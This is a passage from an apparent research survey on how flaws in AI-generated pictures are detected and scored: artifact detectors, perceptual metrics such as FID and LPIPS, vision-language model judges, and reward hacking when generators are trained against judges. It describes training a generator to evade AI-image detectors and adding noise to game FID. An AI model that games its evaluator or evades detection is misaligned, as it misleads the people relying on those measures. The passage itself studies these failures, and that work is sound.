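Two other results suggest that the generator learns more about overall appearance than anatomy from the classifier. By an automated measure of similarity, the method worked about as well with 200 reference pictures as with 1,000, and 200 pictures can't contain many examples of difficult hands. When the researchers used anime or science-fiction pictures as references, the generator adopted those styles, because such a classifier rewards resemblance to whatever references it is given.

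*RealGen* (Ye, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) trained FLUX.1-dev to make pictures that look more like photographs, with less "overly smooth skin". The model was rewarded for getting past two existing detectors of AI-generated pictures, which stayed fixed during training. One detector is based on a VLM and judges visible signs such as greasy skin, malformed hands and unnatural blur. The other responds to patterns of noise and fine detail that viewers can't see.

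The team then had VLMs choose the more realistic of two pictures, one of which was sometimes a real photograph. The VLMs chose FLUX.1-dev's picture over a real photograph 13% of the time before training and 43% after. Adding a language model that rewrote the user's prompt, for example by appending "shot on iPhone", raised that to 50%. A third detector, not used in training, rated the pictures 15% likely to be real on average before training and 32% after. So the training didn't merely exploit the two detectors in the reward, but the third still rated the pictures more likely fake than real on average. These tests relied on detectors and VLMs, so they don't establish how the pictures look to people.

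### Looking generated and looking wrong

Detecting AI-generated pictures is a different task from detecting flaws. A portrait with waxy skin and a well-formed hand looks generated, but nothing in it is malformed. MagicMirror's annotators had to label such pictures normal because their instructions treated an obvious AI look as a matter of style. But people care about that look, and it was a common complaint about Imagen's pictures.

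The larger problem is that a classifier can recognize generated pictures by traces that nobody sees. If the noise in every generated picture has a slight regular pattern, a classifier can ignore the hands and still be right every time. A generator trained against that classifier will learn to remove the pattern. The hands in its pictures may be as bad as before, but the pictures will be harder to identify as fake, which may help people who want to deceive others.

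Visible flaws can still help identify generated pictures. HandEval added its hand score to existing detectors of AI-generated pictures and reported better accuracy on a set of 200 pictures, half of them real. The score can't help when the generated hands are good, and it may wrongly mark a real hand in an unusual pose as malformed. The HAD detector similarly mistook the claws of the comic-book character Wolverine for an extra hand in a photograph.

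### Repairing the finished picture

A detector can also trigger a repair after generation, leaving the generator unchanged. Fang's group and the HAD team both had their detectors mark malformed parts, which another model then redrew. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *3D Hand Mesh-Guided AI-Generated Malformed Hand Refinement with Hand Pose Transformation*, fit a 3D hand model to the malformed hand and used it to guide the redrawing. Their measured gains were small, with a hand-detection program's average confidence rising from 0.90 to 0.92.

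The HAD team redrew each bad part 20 times, then tried to choose the best attempt. Choosing the one with the lowest flaw score worked badly, because the lowest scores often went to pictures where the hand was hidden or had turned into something else, leaving no hand for the detector to flag as malformed. The team got better results by choosing the attempt whose score was closest to half the original score, though this is a workaround with no deeper justification.

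### Does a detector work on the next generator?

Developers need detectors that work on pictures from generators newer than the training data. To test this, the HAD team ran their detector and the one from Fang's group on real portraits and on pictures from generators that HAD didn't include. The table shows the average number of flaws each detector reported per picture.

| Source of the pictures | HumanRefiner detector (trained on SDXL) | HAD detector (trained on four generators) |
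| --- | --- | --- |
| SDXL | 6.22 | 8.46 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 2.51 | 9.98 |
| PixArt-Σ | 2.37 | 1.85 |
| Sana | 4.02 | 1.36 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 1.35 | 0.45 |
| Real portraits | 13.72 | 0.11 |

The detector trained on SDXL's errors was unreliable on images from other sources. It flagged fewer flaws in pictures from Stable Diffusion 1.4, an older and weaker model, than in SDXL's, and it flagged the most in real photographs. The HAD detector ranked the generators in a sensible order and flagged almost nothing in the photographs. Variety in its training data probably explains part of this, but the data also included many real photographs of people, which would reduce false alarms.

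A sensible order doesn't prove that the detector finds new generators' flaws. Nobody labelled the pictures from the unseen generators, so the low count for FLUX.1-dev could mean that it makes few errors or that the detector misses them. The detector's results on HAD's labelled pictures give some reason for concern. Its AP50 for malformed hands was 0.80 on SDXL's pictures but only 0.48 on DALL-E 3's and 0.54 on Midjourney's, even though it was trained on pictures from all three. The better generators made fewer and subtler mistakes, and annotators were less sure about them.

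HandEval provides more direct evidence of transfer. People rated its test pictures, which came from ten generators whose pictures were not in its training data. Hands are a favorable case because a hand should have the same structure whichever generator produces it, and a fused finger from a new model looks much like one from an old model.

New kinds of flaw are harder to detect because a detector has no examples of them until somebody notices and labels them. Labelling rules can delay this further. Under MagicMirror's instructions, annotators would probably have treated the bad grain in pictures from ChatGPT Images 2.5 as a matter of style, and a detector trained on their labels would have learned to classify it as normal.

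## Do perceptual metrics notice what people notice?

Perceptual metrics compare generated pictures with real ones using features from a neural network. Unlike artifact detectors, they don't need labelled flaws, so a new kind of flaw could in principle change the result as soon as it appears.

LPIPS, DISTS and DreamSim measure the difference between two pictures. They work well when a correct version exists, for example when software restores a blurred photograph and the sharp original is available, but a newly generated picture has no correct version. FID, KID and CMMD compare a large collection of generated pictures with a large collection of real ones. They give one number for the whole collection, so a developer can't use them to find the flawed pictures or to pick the best of ten attempts.

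### Comparing two pictures

*The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric* (Zhang, Isola and colleagues, 2018) introduced LPIPS because older formulas for comparing images often disagree with people. For instance, blurring a picture hardly changes the squared error, but people notice it at once. The researchers collected 484,000 judgments. For each one, a person saw a small square from a photograph and two altered versions of it, and chose the version closer to the original, usually in about three seconds. The alterations included noise, blur, compression and the errors made by programs that sharpen or colorize pictures.

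LPIPS passes both squares through a network that had learned to classify photographs, and compares the features at every position in several layers:

$$\text{LPIPS}(a, b) = \sum_{k} \frac{1}{N_k} \sum_{p=1}^{N_k} \left\lVert w_k \odot \left(f_{k,p}(a) - f_{k,p}(b)\right) \right\rVert^2$$

Here $f_{k,p}(a)$ and $f_{k,p}(b)$ are the features of the original and the altered version at position $p$ in layer $k$, which has $N_k$ positions. The weights $w_k$ set how much each feature counts, and the researchers fitted them to people's choices.

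People agreed with one another 73.9% of the time. Squared error and two other traditional formulas matched people's judgments about 63% of the time, while features from three existing networks matched them 67 to 69% of the time before any fitting. Fitting the weights added at most 1.5 percentage points on the output of real image-processing programs, so most of the improvement over the traditional formulas came from features the networks had learned for another purpose.

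The researchers made the squares only 64 pixels wide so that people would judge fine detail rather than content, but a square that small can hardly show whether a body has three arms. The formula also averages over positions, so a bad fingertip counts roughly in proportion to its area, much as it does in a generator's original training loss. DISTS, a related metric, also compares average texture, according to *Evaluating Perceptual Distance Models by Fitting Binomial Distributions to Two-Alternative Forced Choice* (2024). This allows two patches of grass to match even if their individual blades differ.

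*DreamSim* (Fu, Tamir and colleagues, 2023) asked people to compare whole pictures. The researchers used Stable Diffusion 1.4 to generate 100,000 sets of three pictures, each set from a single prompt. Participants chose which of two pictures looked more like the third. The researchers dropped a set as soon as anyone disagreed, which left 20,019 sets with about seven identical votes each. They wanted instinctive choices that people share, which *DreamSim* notes need not be "easily articulated".

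The team combined the features of three networks and tuned them on these choices. The metric agreed with people on 96.2% of new sets, compared with 90.8% for the same features before tuning, so it clearly learned a judgement from choices that nobody explained. LPIPS's lower figures aren't comparable because they come from data that includes cases where people disagreed.

But people were judging similarity, not correctness. Stable Diffusion 1.4 often draws malformed hands, so some of the reference pictures probably contained them. If a hand in the reference has six fingers, a picture of a hand with six fingers matches it better than one with five.

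### Comparing two collections

Researchers most often compare generators by their Fréchet Inception Distance, or FID, which dates from 2017. Inception is a network that learned to sort photographs into the 1,000 categories of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures. It turns each picture into 2,048 numbers. FID compares the averages of those numbers, and how they vary together, between real and generated pictures. Yang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation*, give the formula:

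$$\text{FID} = \lVert \mu_r - \mu_g \rVert^2 + \text{Tr}\left(\Sigma_r + \Sigma_g - 2(\Sigma_r \Sigma_g)^{1/2}\right)$$

The $\mu$ terms are the averages for real and generated pictures, and the $\Sigma$ terms are the covariances, which describe each feature's spread and the correlations between features. A lower FID is supposed to be better. With a single feature, the formula reduces to $(\mu_1 - \mu_2)^2 + (\sigma_1 - \sigma_2)^2$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation.

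A feature that equals 1 when a picture contains a malformed hand and 0 otherwise would always be 0 on real pictures. If 5% of the generated pictures had a malformed hand, the feature would average 0.05 on them with a standard deviation of about 0.218, so it would add 0.05² + 0.218², or 0.05, to the FID.

Suppose that every generated picture also has a faint tint, which shifts ten other features by 0.5 each. If the features vary independently, the tint adds 10 × 0.5², or 2.5, which is fifty times as much as the hands add. Even if every generated picture had a malformed hand, the hand feature would add only 1.

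A real network might have several features that respond to a bad hand, or none, and the FID formula doesn't account for how much people mind a difference. FID may therefore barely change when a generator makes a rare mistake that every viewer would notice.

KID uses the same Inception features as FID but, according to *M3-Score* (2026), replaces the Fréchet distance with maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). MMD uses a formula to measure how similar two pictures' features are. It adds the average similarity among the real pictures to the average among the generated ones, then subtracts twice the average similarity between the two collections. CMMD uses MMD with features from CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with their captions.

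MMD doesn't solve the problem of rare defects. Suppose 95% of a generator's pictures are just like real ones and 5% have bad hands. The squared MMD that KID and CMMD report is then only 1/400 (0.05²) of what it would be if every picture had bad hands.

FID can also miss differences that affect every picture. In *What FID Hides*, Chen (2026) started with 512 small images of random noise and optimized them only until the averages and covariances of their Inception features resembled those of ImageNet photographs. The images still looked like noise, but their FID was 24.7, better than the 58.6 for 512 real photographs that weren't in the reference collection. (Both numbers are high because small collections inflate FID.) Chen also proves that for any real pictures whose features vary at all, some different distribution of features has the same averages and covariances, and so an FID of zero.

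### Do the metrics agree with people?

*HYPE* (Zhou et al., 2019) measures realism by how often generated pictures fool people. One version of the test shows each picture only briefly and finds the viewing time at which fakes start to pass as real. A cheaper version sets no time limit and counts mistakes. In an early run of this version on faces, people misjudged 19.0% of pictures when the fakes came from an ordinary StyleGAN, and 27.6% when a setting called truncation kept StyleGAN to more typical faces.

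Truncation makes the faces less varied. Someone looking at one face at a time can't notice that, but it should worsen the score on a metric that compares collections. So when FID doesn't match people's judgments of realism, it could be measuring a loss of variety that they can't see.

*Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics* (Stein, Cresswell and colleagues, 2023) checked this explanation in a much larger study. More than 1,000 paid participants gave 207,000 answers about whether pictures from four datasets and 41 generators were real or generated. No common metric that used Inception features correlated strongly with how often people were fooled, except on CIFAR10, a dataset of tiny pictures. Diffusion models usually fooled people most, yet FID often ranked GANs above them. Differences in variety didn't explain the mismatch.

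The researchers also mapped which parts of a picture most influenced the distance. For portraits, the most influential Inception features were typically outside the face. That is a serious weakness, because flaws in generated faces often show in the ears, eyes, neck and hair, according to *Smaller, Faster, Cheaper* (2025), a thesis on efficient machine learning. Inception learned to recognize ImageNet's categories, and that training does not prepare it well for judging faces. *When Are Two Scores Better Than One?* (2026) cites Kynkäänniemi and colleagues' finding that FID depends partly on whether generated and real pictures fall into the same mix of ImageNet categories.

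When Stein's group replaced Inception with DINOv2, CLIP or another recent network, the ranking of generators agreed much better with people's judgments. The choice of features matters more than the formula, since Fréchet distance and the kernel distance behind KID ranked the generators almost identically when they used the same features.

A metric can rank generators correctly without responding to badly drawn hands, though. A generator that draws bad hands usually has worse textures and layouts too, so a metric that responds only to texture might still rank it correctly. The study shows that distances on DINOv2 features follow overall realism, but not that they respond to particular defects.

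The same caution applies to the strongest recent result in favor of Fréchet distances. *WaiT for the Signal* (2026) tested two versions on 116 groups of distorted pictures, which people had compared more than a million times. The distances correlated with people's ratings at about 0.7. However, every picture in a group had the same distortion, such as blur or noise. That is the easiest case for a metric based on averages, and much easier than a generator that spoils one hand in twenty.

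Jayasumana, Ramalingam and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking FID*, proposed CMMD after finding cases where FID contradicted human raters. They also found that FID fails to reflect the gradual improvement of a picture during generation and gives inconsistent results when the number of pictures changes. *Rethinking FID Through the Geometry of the Reference Dataset* (2026) reports that stronger distortion can sometimes improve the FID score, and that the link between FID and quality depends in part on how tightly the real pictures cluster in feature space.

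Other studies have found that metrics and people disagree in both directions. In *One-Step Offline Distillation of Diffusion-based Models via Koopman Modeling* (2025), people could hardly tell apart the faces made by two generators, despite a gap in FID. *Benchmarking the Alignment of Data-Quality Metrics, Human Judgment and Land-Cover Segmentation Performance* (2026) found that, on satellite images, FID, KID and LPIPS respond to severe damage but can miss the finer features that people use to judge realism.

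The clearest disagreement between FID and human judgment comes from ImageNet. Yang and colleagues measured an FID of 1.68 for real photographs that weren't in the reference collection. Many recent generators score lower, so by that measure their images are more realistic than real photographs. Yet when 17 people compared grids of nine pictures, they preferred the real photographs to the images from the strongest generator in the study.

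### Sharper pictures, but better bodies?

A newly generated picture has no correct version to compare it with, but metrics that compare pairs of pictures are still useful in training because engineers often start with a real picture and have the network recover it.

Many generators work on compressed pictures, so engineers first train an autoencoder, a network that compresses a picture and reconstructs it. If they train it with squared error alone, the reconstruction comes out blurry. The network can't recover every hair, so it outputs an average of the possible hairs, which gives the lowest expected error. Engineers therefore commonly add LPIPS and an adversarial loss from a discriminator, which both favor sharp texture. *Face2Scene* (2026) uses the same three losses to restore damaged photographs.

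An autoencoder that reconstructs fine detail well may keep small faces and fingers from being smeared. But it learns to reproduce the picture it receives, so if the generator produces a hand with six fingers, a better autoencoder will make all six sharper without correcting the number.

Engineers can also add a perceptual loss to the generator's own training. *One-step Latent-free Image Generation with Pixel Mean Flows* (2026) does this with LPIPS, and *A Language-Informed Loss for Visual Generation* (2026) also tests DINOv2 and SigLIP 2, a network similar to CLIP. The latter gives the combined loss as

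$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{pixel}} + \mathbf{1}_{t > \tau}\, \lambda\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{perceptual}}$$

The weight $\lambda$ is 0.1 for LPIPS and 0.01 for the other two. The factor $\mathbf{1}_{t > \tau}$ switches the perceptual part off until the noise falls below a threshold. When a picture is still mostly noise, the network's best guess is a blur, and comparing it with a sharp photograph isn't very informative.

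That switch probably limits how much the loss can improve anatomy. Generators settle the rough layout of a picture while it is still noisy, so a third arm may already be in place by the time the perceptual loss applies. The reported gains are consistent with this limit. *Perceptually Regularized Diffusion Model for Image Super-Resolution* (2026) describes an earlier perceptual loss for generators that work on compressed pictures, and credits it with better sharpness and realism.

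A Fréchet distance doesn't have this restriction, because it compares finished pictures and doesn't need a matching original. It was hard to use in training because a reliable estimate takes tens of thousands of pictures, and a training step usually produces about a thousand at most. Yang's group solved this by keeping running averages of the features from recent steps. At each step, they update the averages with the newest pictures and calculate how changing those pictures alone would lower the distance.

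They trained copies of one generator on the features of different networks. The last column below shows how far the generated images are from real photographs, measured with six networks on a scale where real photographs score 1.

| Features used in the loss | FID | Average distance over six networks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No further training | 3.31 | 13.70 |
| Inception | 0.81 | 10.81 |
| DINOv2 | 4.89 | 8.47 |
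| SigLIP 2 | 7.71 | 5.85 |
| SigLIP 2, Inception and MAE | 0.94 | 4.20 |
| (Real photographs) | 1.68 | 1.00 |

MAE is a network that learned by filling in hidden parts of pictures. All the trained versions in the paper's samples look better than the original, but the one with the lowest FID doesn't look best. Generators trained on newer networks' features produce objects with better structure, even where the FID got worse. Voters also preferred generators trained on the combined features to the originals in all three generator families the team tested.

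Training a generator too hard on the wrong features makes its pictures look worse. When Yang's group deliberately pushed two Inception-based scores to extremes, FID improved from the original's 3.31 to 2.09, but the pictures had obvious artifacts and unnatural colors. Gao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *AdvFD*, found a simpler way to improve FID without improving the pictures. They left a generator unchanged, optimized a noise pattern to lower FID, and added that pattern to every picture. FID fell from 3.31 to 2.56, although the noise was plainly visible.

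Gao's group then added another network to the training loss. Like a discriminator, it keeps learning new features that separate real pictures from generated ones. On one generator, training on fixed features alone gave an average distance of 5.46, as measured by three networks not used in training. Adding the new network lowered it to 3.20. The group's sample pictures show cleaner textures, more coherent objects and fewer artifacts.

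None of this establishes that generated bodies improved. Both groups worked mainly with 256-pixel ImageNet pictures and measured Fréchet distances. Yang's voters chose the grid with higher visual fidelity, which could mean better texture as easily as better anatomy. The closest result to an anatomical gain is "better object structure", which rests on the researchers' own reading of examples.

Training on a Fréchet distance could still eventually help correct malformed hands. In the worked example, the tint adds fifty times as much to the distance as the hands do, but once training has removed the tint, the hands account for all the remaining distance. This only works if some feature responds to malformed hands. Developers could ensure that by taking features from an artifact detector, but then they would again depend on people to label the flaws.

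## Can a vision-language model judge in place of people?

Parthasarathy and colleagues still call human evaluation the gold standard but say the pace of new models makes it hard to carry out. Developers therefore often ask a VLM instead. It can judge any picture within seconds, and anyone can tell it in plain words what to look for. For example, Li, Gao and colleagues had GPT-4.1 compare 300 pairs of pictures and told it to look for "malformed limbs, incorrect number of fingers, or fused objects".

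The judge that Li, Shi and colleagues used for anatomy agreed with people in 82% of cases. But a single agreement figure doesn't separate missed flaws from false alarms, and the two affect training very differently.

### Models released since the summer of 2026

*Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 VLMs on a task that 1,667 adults had already done: telling real portrait photographs from copies that ChatGPT or Imagen 3 had generated in 2025. The adults were right 85% of the time, and those in their twenties 88.5%. The best of 14 models tested in June did about as well as the young adults. In July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reached 92.8%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 identified all 132 generated portraits but also labeled 22.7% of the real ones as generated, which lowered its average accuracy to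 88.6%.

The d′ measure from the radiology experiments makes the comparison fairer, because it ignores how readily a judge raises an alarm:

$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

$H$ is the share of generated (or flawed) pictures that the judge flags, and $F$ is the share of the others that it flags by mistake. The function $z$ converts a share into a position on a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes 1. Claude Fable 5 scored 3.41 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3.13, compared with 2.33 for people in their twenties. Both models could tell the portraits apart better than people, but Fable 5 lost most of that advantage by flagging pictures too readily. People of every age missed generated portraits about as often as they flagged real ones. Few of the models were this balanced, and Claude Opus 4.8 flagged 68% of the real photographs as generated.

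Recognizing that a portrait is generated is a different task from finding a flaw in it. The closest evidence on false alarms in even newer models comes from medicine. *Trick-or-Treat* (2026) tested three models on 40 clinical photographs that mostly showed nothing seriously wrong. GPT-6 Astra reported abnormalities that weren't there in 37.5% of the photographs, Gemini 4 Argon in 35% and Claude Fable 5.1 in 25%. Fable 5.1 also missed findings in 27.5% of another 40 photographs, which more often showed serious conditions.

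Newer models seem to catch small drawing errors that older ones miss. *The Agentic Scientist* (2026) used two VLMs to score the same AI-generated scientific diagrams. One method, which often left arrows dangling or disconnected, ranked first with Gemini 3.1 Pro as the judge (56.5) and last with GPT-6 Astra (18.3), because Astra treated the bad arrows as disqualifying and Gemini overlooked them. Either ranking alone would not show how much the choice of judge affects the results.

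Model judges are more reliable when they rank whole systems than when they judge single images. In *PixelBench* (2026), which tested 12 models on pixel art, no model moved more than two places between the automated ranking and the human one. Each model's score is an average over 100 tasks, so many mistakes cancel out. In *Modality Maturity Index* (2026), a Gemini model and human annotators agreed on whether an image was correct for 66.5% of 415 generated images, where chance would give about 50%. *GenPuzzle* (2026) uses Gemini 3.1 Pro as its judge but still sends unclear pictures to people. Training a generator depends on single verdicts, although random mistakes, unlike systematic ones, should partly average out there too.

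### Missed flaws and false alarms

Zhang, Sun and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether VLMs can find visible flaws. They gave 20 models the four multiple-choice questions that their human raters had answered almost perfectly, and each model answered the questions separately. The first question asked whether there was an artifact. The other three, about the part, the box and the description, included "none of these" as an option. The set contained flawed pictures, real photographs and 119 generated pictures used as clean controls.

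In the table, the final column is a calculation from the measured rates, for a generator that spoils one picture in ten.

| Judge | Flawed pictures flagged | Real photographs flagged | All four answers right on flawed pictures | Flags that would be correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People | 100% | 0.5% | 100% | 96% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99% | 50% | 53% | 18% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 86% | 32% | 33% | 23% |
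| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 83% | 7% | 33% | 58% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 48% | 0% | 12% | 100% |
| GPT-5.4 | 5% | 0% | 2% | 100% |

If the generator makes 1,000 pictures and 100 are flawed, Gemini 3.1 Pro would flag 99 of the flawed ones, but also about 447 of the 900 clean ones. Only about 18% of its flags would be correct, because clean pictures outnumber flawed ones nine to one.

The two Gemini models have very different results in the table but nearly the same d′, about 2.5. The cheaper Flash Lite separates flawed pictures from photographs as well as Pro does, but it has a higher threshold for answering yes. Differences in threshold therefore explain some of the gap between models on this question.

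The best threshold depends on the use. Suppose a developer generates 1,000 pictures and discards every one the judge flags. Gemini 3.1 Pro would leave about 453, with fewer than one flawed picture among them on average. Claude Opus 4.6 would leave 952, with 52 flawed. Gemini's false alarms hardly matter if making more pictures takes little compute. They matter much more when the judge's verdict is the training reward, as when DiffDoctor's oversensitive early detector made the generator's pictures blurry.

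These calculations probably overstate how well the judges would do, because they assume that a judge flags a clean generated picture no more often than a real photograph. Results on the 119 controls suggest that this assumption is wrong. Each control is a generated picture that the researchers later damaged in one place. The models saw the undamaged version with the same options for part, box and description, and the right answer was always "none of these". Claude Opus 4.6 got all three questions right on 96% of real photographs but on only 0.8% of the controls, and Gemini 3.1 Pro got all three right on none of the controls. The instructions told models to treat anything they took for a real photograph as free of artifacts, so Opus may have done well on photographs by recognizing that they were photographs. That would not help a judge used in training, which sees only generated pictures.

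A model can also answer "yes" correctly without finding the flaw. Gemini 3.1 Pro flagged almost every flawed picture, but in 19% of them it chose the wrong description, and in another 27% it chose the right description but the wrong part or box. On 148 of the 475 flawed pictures, no model got all four answers right. In the small pilot by Käs and colleagues, GPT-5's reasons missed the main anatomical errors even when it had picked the better of two bodies.

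A model's written reasons may simply follow from its verdict. Kim and colleagues collected 3,738 one-sentence explanations from models, and about half mentioned overly smooth skin or surfaces. When a model gave that reason for a generated portrait, it was right 24 percentage points more often than usual for those portraits. When it gave the same reason for a real photograph, it was right 78 points less often than usual. "Too smooth" was largely what the models wrote once they had answered "AI". About half of the people in the earlier study said they had relied on feeling or intuition, but none of the models' explanations mentioned either.

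### Seeing what is usually there

VLMs miss some flaws because they have learned what things normally look like. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (Vo, Dang and colleagues, 2025) used an image editor to add a leg to pictures of 91 animals, then asked five models to count the legs. The models counted correctly in every unaltered picture, but were right only about 1% of the time for three-legged birds and 2.5% for five-legged mammals. The study also altered logos, flags, game boards and other familiar patterns. Across all tasks, 76% of answers matched the expected wrong answer.

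The rest of the picture makes this mistake more likely. Accuracy rose by 21 percentage points when Vo's group blanked out the background, and fell by 2 to 6 points when they wrote the subject's name on the image, such as the brand of a shoe. On a subset of the questions, accuracy rose with longer reasoning to a peak of about 40%, then fell as the reasoning grew longer still.

Those models date from early 2025, but the problem has persisted. *Seeing What Is Actually There* (Sun, Tu and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-5 answered 78% of questions correctly on ordinary images and 47% on altered ones. The prompts deliberately reminded the model of the usual answer, which makes this a harsh test.

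Models show the same pattern on generated pictures that nobody has altered. In *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked 23 models about generated pictures without showing them the prompts. When a picture did not match its prompt, the models' average accuracy was 10 points lower, and 89% of their wrong answers described what the prompt had called for. Such pictures may also be harder in other ways. Still, this weakness is a problem in a judge of artifacts, which has to report departures from the expected, such as a sixth finger.

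VLMs can also make the opposite mistake and find flaws in normal bodies. Parthasarathy's group rendered images of a 3D human model, half with joints in the normal range and half with joints outside it. A human evaluator sorted 78% of them correctly, while GPT-4o got 51.6% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 52%, barely better than chance. The models often called a running or kicking figure anatomically impossible. When the researchers had the models estimate the joint angles before answering, the estimates were reasonable but the verdicts were no better. A small VLM trained on such images reached only 57.6%.

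The same study found a correlation of 0.46 between GPT-4o's ratings of overall quality and people's, slightly below PickScore's 0.50, so its claim that models align well with people on overall quality is generous. The anatomy results are much worse, and a developer who checked only the overall ratings would miss this. All of these models are from 2024, so the scores are out of date.

### Getting more out of the same model

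A model that answers "no artifact" may still have picked up signs of one. In Zhang's test, the open model Qwen3.5-35B-A3B answered yes for only 21% of flawed pictures but chose the right description for 52% of them, where guessing would give 20%. Most of those correct descriptions were for pictures for which it had answered no. Seeing the options helped somewhat, but that can't explain a result so far above guessing. *Must You See Fakes to Catch Fakes?* (2026) relies on similar hidden knowledge. Its detector of generated pictures is never trained on such pictures and uses what a VLM already associates with the idea "AI-generated".

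Burgess, Abdal and colleagues (2026), in *ArtifactLens*, tried to draw out this knowledge without changing the model's weights. Their system works in four steps:

1. It divides the task among specialists, each of which looks for one type of error, such as a deformed face or a missing foot. All of them use the same VLM with different prompts.
2. Another program finds the relevant regions, such as each person, and crops them. The specialist receives the crop along with the whole picture. If any specialist reports an error in any crop, the system flags the picture.
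3. The prompt includes ten labelled examples that resemble the picture under test. They come in pairs that look alike, except that one picture has the flaw and the other doesn't.
4. A language model writes several versions of the instructions, tests them on labelled pictures, and uses the scores to write better ones.

The matched pairs serve the same purpose as the damaged copies that Li, Shi and colleagues used to train generators. Cropping makes small flaws easier to see, but Sun's group found that crops and enlargements improved the answers of GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 and barely changed or worsened those of several open models.

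Burgess's group compared the system with detectors trained on tens of thousands of labelled pictures or more. They used five collections of generated people and measured F1, which combines precision $P$ (the share of flags that are correct) and recall $R$ (the share of flawed pictures that the detector flags):

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

| Detector | F1 | Precision | Recall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
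| MagicMirror's trained detector | 0.754 | 0.808 | 0.720 |
| HAD's trained detector | 0.758 | 0.773 | 0.759 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro alone | 0.560 | 0.817 | 0.435 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro in ArtifactLens | 0.817 | 0.755 | 0.906 |
| GPT-4o alone | 0.217 | 0.807 | 0.135 |
| GPT-4o in ArtifactLens | 0.802 | 0.766 | 0.865 |

The main results used up to 5,000 labelled pictures. With 400, the average F1 was 0.744, slightly below the two trained detectors.

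Between 50% and 70% of the test pictures are flawed, so a program that flagged every picture would get an F1 between 0.67 and 0.82. If two thirds of the pictures are flawed, the table implies that Gemini 2.5 Pro wrongly flags about 20% of clean pictures on its own and about 59% in ArtifactLens. So a good part of the higher F1 comes from a lower threshold for calling a picture flawed.

The rest is a real improvement. On the same assumption, d′ rises from about 0.7 to 1.1 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 0.4 to 1.0 for GPT-4o, while the two trained detectors score about 1.0 and 0.8. These figures are rough because they come from averages over five collections. By this measure, ArtifactLens roughly matches the trained detectors with far fewer labels. A developer whose generator rarely makes mistakes would need to tune the system on a more realistic mix of pictures, or most of its flags would be wrong.

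People found these pictures much harder than the ones in Zhang's test. Ten people checked 600 of them for malformed hands, and their majority vote had an F1 of 0.701 against the annotators' original labels. They missed 38% of the hands the annotators had marked. Small or blurred hands and crowded scenes caused much of the disagreement, so a system that scores higher than people here does so partly by predicting how strict the annotators were.

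### Why examples help more than instructions

Burgess and colleagues also removed parts of the system and measured F1 again on MagicMirror's test pictures.

| Version | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full system | 0.849 | 0.795 | 0.817 | 0.544 |
| Without examples | 0.800 | 0.756 | 0.358 | 0.125 |
| Without tuned instructions | 0.846 | 0.733 | 0.819 | 0.647 |
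| Without either | 0.733 | 0.527 | 0.271 | 0.154 |

GPT-4o and the small open model Qwen2.5-VL-7B were nearly useless as judges without examples. Adding tuned instructions to the examples didn't help GPT-4o. Qwen did better without the tuned instructions, perhaps because each model wrote its own instructions and a small model writes poor ones. The Gemini models achieved most of their improvement with either examples or tuned instructions alone.

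An instruction to flag "deformed hands" doesn't specify what counts as deformed, and nobody can write that definition down. Labelled pictures can show what annotators count as a flaw, for example whether they accept a blurred fingertip. Half of the examples are flawed and half are clean, which probably also makes the model more likely to answer "artifact".

Instructions can also change the VLM's reluctance to flag pictures, but the language models that wrote them tended to increase it by telling the VLM to flag a picture only if it was very confident. The researchers fixed this by asking for instructions at randomly chosen levels of confidence, which raised F1 by 0.049 in a separate test. Arranging the examples in matched pairs raised F1 by 0.036.

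When a model relies on examples, its verdict depends on which ones are in the prompt. Kim's group ran their test six times with different labelled portraits in the prompt, and on average a model changed its answer at least once on a quarter of the pictures. Some of these changes were ordinary variation between runs. Claude Fable 5 was the steadiest, changing its answer on 11% of the pictures.

With enough labels, developers can train the VLM itself. Zhao and colleagues put the same questions about structural artifacts to VLMs and five human experts. The best expert was right 67.6% of the time and Gemini 3 Pro 65.9%. A small open model, Ovis2.5-9B, scored 75.4% before training on the researchers' question set and 82.1% after.

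They then had this trained model direct an image editor. The model checked each picture, wrote an instruction to fix it, and checked the result, repeating this until it rated the picture acceptable. The pictures came out worse on all six automated measures of quality than after a single edit without the model's guidance. In some examples, later rounds of editing added blocks of color or dense speckles.

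## What happens when a generator is trained hard against its judge?

Zhao and colleagues' editing loop satisfied its judge but made the pictures worse. The same thing can happen on a larger scale when engineers train a generator to raise a judge's score. Researchers call it reward hacking when the score rises but the quality it is supposed to measure stays the same or falls.

A judge can be accurate on ordinary pictures and still fail in this way. Suppose its score is a picture's real quality plus an unrelated error, each with a standard deviation of 1. The highest score among 100 pictures will be about 3.5 points above average, but half of that will be error, because choosing the highest score also favors pictures that the judge overrates.

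Quality still improves in this example. Training can do more damage than selection because it can produce pictures that the original generator would almost never have made. The judge learned from ordinary pictures, so its scores for unusual ones are unreliable, and training moves the generator toward pictures the judge scores too highly. Once the easy improvements are gone, the changes that raise the score fastest may make the pictures worse.

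Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured this effect for language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used a large reward model in place of people and trained smaller reward models on its judgments. As they optimized text against a small model, its score kept rising, while the large model's score rose and then fell.

### Artifacts under every reward

In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) studied the problem in Janus-Pro, an open image generator from DeepSeek. They trained copies of it on different rewards: the second version of HPS; an object detector that checks for the things named in the prompt; a VLM trained to judge whether a picture matches its prompt; and HPS combined with the detector.

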